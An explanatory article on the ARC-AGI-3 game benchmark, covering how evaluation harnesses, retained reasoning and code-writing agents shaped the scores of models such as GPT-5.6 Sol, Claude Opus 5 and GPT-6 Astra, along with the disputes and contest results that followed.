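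Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, has no verified score because the Foundation would not test it on hidden games under Anthropic's data-retention terms, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says a short testing window allowed only one ARC-AGI-3 run, at less than the model's maximum reasoning effort. Opus 5 still finished five public games that no model had finished before. That brought the total to six of 25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

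### What a model lost between moves

OpenAI's models write their reasoning in private messages before they reply. When the Foundation's harness discarded these messages after each move, GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, and most of that text was game screens. Each cell of a screen takes at least one character, so the model could see at most 42 screens, but even the shortest public game takes people well over 100 actions. By the later levels, the model could therefore no longer see the early ones, which introduce the rules.

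Two settings in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, address these problems. Retained reasoning keeps the private messages in the conversation. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the summary can include a rule learned on the first level even after the screens that revealed it are gone.

OpenAI turned on both settings and ran Sol on the public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level in official tests, Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI reports a single score for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

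Journalists compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and declared Sol the winner. The two scores are not comparable because Opus 5 was tested on the hidden games, which are harder.

### The dispute over the harness

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he considered general-purpose settings fair if they were available to every API customer and not designed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and costs clearly.

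ARC Prize defended using the same set-up for every model as the way to compare them fairly, but the set-up may not have treated all companies equally. According to The Decoder, one dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

The Foundation kept its harness bare because a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games, in which case a high score partly measures the designers' intelligence. It wanted the official test to put an AI in the position of a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. It argued that a future AGI would not need help designed for a particular task.

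The Foundation's main evidence came from a harness built by researchers at Duke University. The harness lets a model write Python code to search the record of its moves, so that it doesn't have to keep every screen in its context. The researchers developed it on ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the Foundation then tested it on public games the researchers had not seen. On a version of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that models could read the screens well enough, and that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

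The first conclusion follows from the tr87 result, but the second is too strong. The harness's designers were unfamiliar with tr87, so their work carried over to at least one new game. Most of the human testers also failed bp35, so it is a hard test. A harness can help enormously in one game and not at all in another, which is a good reason to report its scores separately.

ARC Prize also predicted in its technical paper that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products. It gave the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in steps. Outsiders first added it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction fit the prediction fairly well, because they are general features of OpenAI's service and do some of what the Duke team had needed its own software to do.

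### One model under two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation adopted the Provider Adapter harness as a second official test when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
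| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the others are close. The amount of thinking hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter harness but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because the model had to reconstruct more of the game at each move there.

Oddly, the bottom row shows that with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness can preserve it. Retained reasoning also seems to explain only part of the improvement. A model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to retain, yet Astra's score at that setting still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from better handling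 of the conversation.

Astra scored nearly 100% because it was a much better model than GPT-5.6 Sol and because its harness preserved its memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) contradicts the Foundation's conclusion in its headline, but a harness that only preserves a model's memory can't solve a game. In OpenAI's July experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games without either, and needed its memory to reach nearly 100%.

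The harness also affects which model ranks first. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads under the Provider Adapter harness with 100%. Switching from Standard to Provider Adapter raises Gemini 4 Argon's score by almost 48 percentage points and Fable 5.2's by only about 16. A Standard score therefore partly reflects how well a model writes notes for itself. That skill is useful, but human testers never had to rely on it because they kept their memory between moves.

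Keeping the memory also saves money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best Standard run. The cheaper run still cost about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Agents that write the rules as a program

Independent developers had reported scores near 100% on the public games as early as July, with models that did far worse in official tests. Many of their agents turned each game into a programming problem. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes how Schema, a harness by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, does this.

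The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, for example which cells form an object and which of its properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the screen. Schema runs the program against the record of everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. Once the program reproduces the record, the model can use the program to search for a solution and then play only the moves it has chosen.

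This method suits RHAE well, because an agent can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game without losing points. StochasticGoose, the winner of the 2025 contest, had to make its mistakes in the game itself.

Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat flattering because when a game scored under 80%, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, a second chance that human testers didn't get.

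Other agents reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers post their own results, lists Tycho at 100%, Retrodict at 99.9% and Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 at 99.0%, all from July. Their costs ranged from $400 to $2,986. Retrodict requires a proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the agent uses any moves on it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

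Rodionov's agent wrote the rules as a program, regularly simplified that program and checked that it matched the record exactly. Rodionov (2026) acknowledged in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that combining these ideas made it impossible to tell which one was responsible for the agent's performance.

An agent doesn't have to be designed for games to score well on ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA built AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, and gave it a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stalls. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that AVO, using Claude Opus 5, scored 100% by completing all 183 public levels. The company presented this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but 30% is also Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, so the comparison probably mixes two sets of games and exaggerates the agent's effect.

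Scores on the public games are less meaningful than official ones. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them, adjust an agent until it plays them well and publish only the best run. ARC Prize normally doesn't check the results. The Foundation built as much human knowledge as possible into its own entry on the community leaderboard, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%.

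The July scores are still good evidence that models available then could work out many of these games when they had code and a reliable record. Several teams reached these scores independently with similar methods, and it is unlikely that all of them merely encoded the answers. However, the scores are a poor guide to how the same agents would do on games their developers had never seen.

### The open-source contest

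The 2026 prize competition tested that second question more strictly. Entries ran offline on the 55 fully private games, so they couldn't call OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Winners also had to publish their code.

Tufa Labs won the first interim prize, which closed on June 30, with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, it used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. The Duck puts the state of the game into Python variables, then alternates between reasoning, running code and making a move. It can look at the screen as a picture or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region.

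The Duck also deletes its oldest messages to make room for new ones, much as the Foundation's July harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably does little harm because what it has stored in Python remains available.

Tufa Labs found that its hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better models and from letting the model see pictures. Similarly, the third-placed entry's developer had built a system for generating several possible moves and choosing among them, but the entry's best run had that system switched off.

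Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest with a score of 72.56%. No one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, and her co-authors won first place in the accompanying paper competition for an approach that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

The winning score is striking because small models did badly in the official tests. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. If Tufa Labs' final entry still used a model about the size of The Duck's, a suitable harness made a far larger difference for small models than for Astra. The comparison is rough, since the contest and the official tests used different hidden games.

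The low scores also show that skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, only slightly better than Inkling 2 Small, but its lead was larger on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 72.4%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which the Foundation's list doesn't specify.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra wrote unusually compact notes. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the three changes are listed in the order the model meant to make them. In wa30, Astra used a single line to record the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen such shorthand from other models, but found Astra's more precise.

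These notes are close to a program. The Foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code, and there Astra wrote real programs. In the maze game tu93, it started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for moving guards, and for checking its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

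Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Before the launch, the Foundation thought that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that an AI system able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person.

That forecast was wrong for frontier models, though it still holds for brute-force search. ARC Prize now says results are nearly all-or-nothing, because a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. If so, a middling score such as Astra's 62.7% mostly reflects levels the model never worked out rather than slow play.

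The hidden games make it very unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions. But a company could still have trained its model on large numbers of similar games, which the Foundation's technical paper lists as a form of overfitting. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss this possibility.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was an AGI. It said it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and noted that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. Faisal says it plans to launch the new benchmark in the first quarter of 2027.
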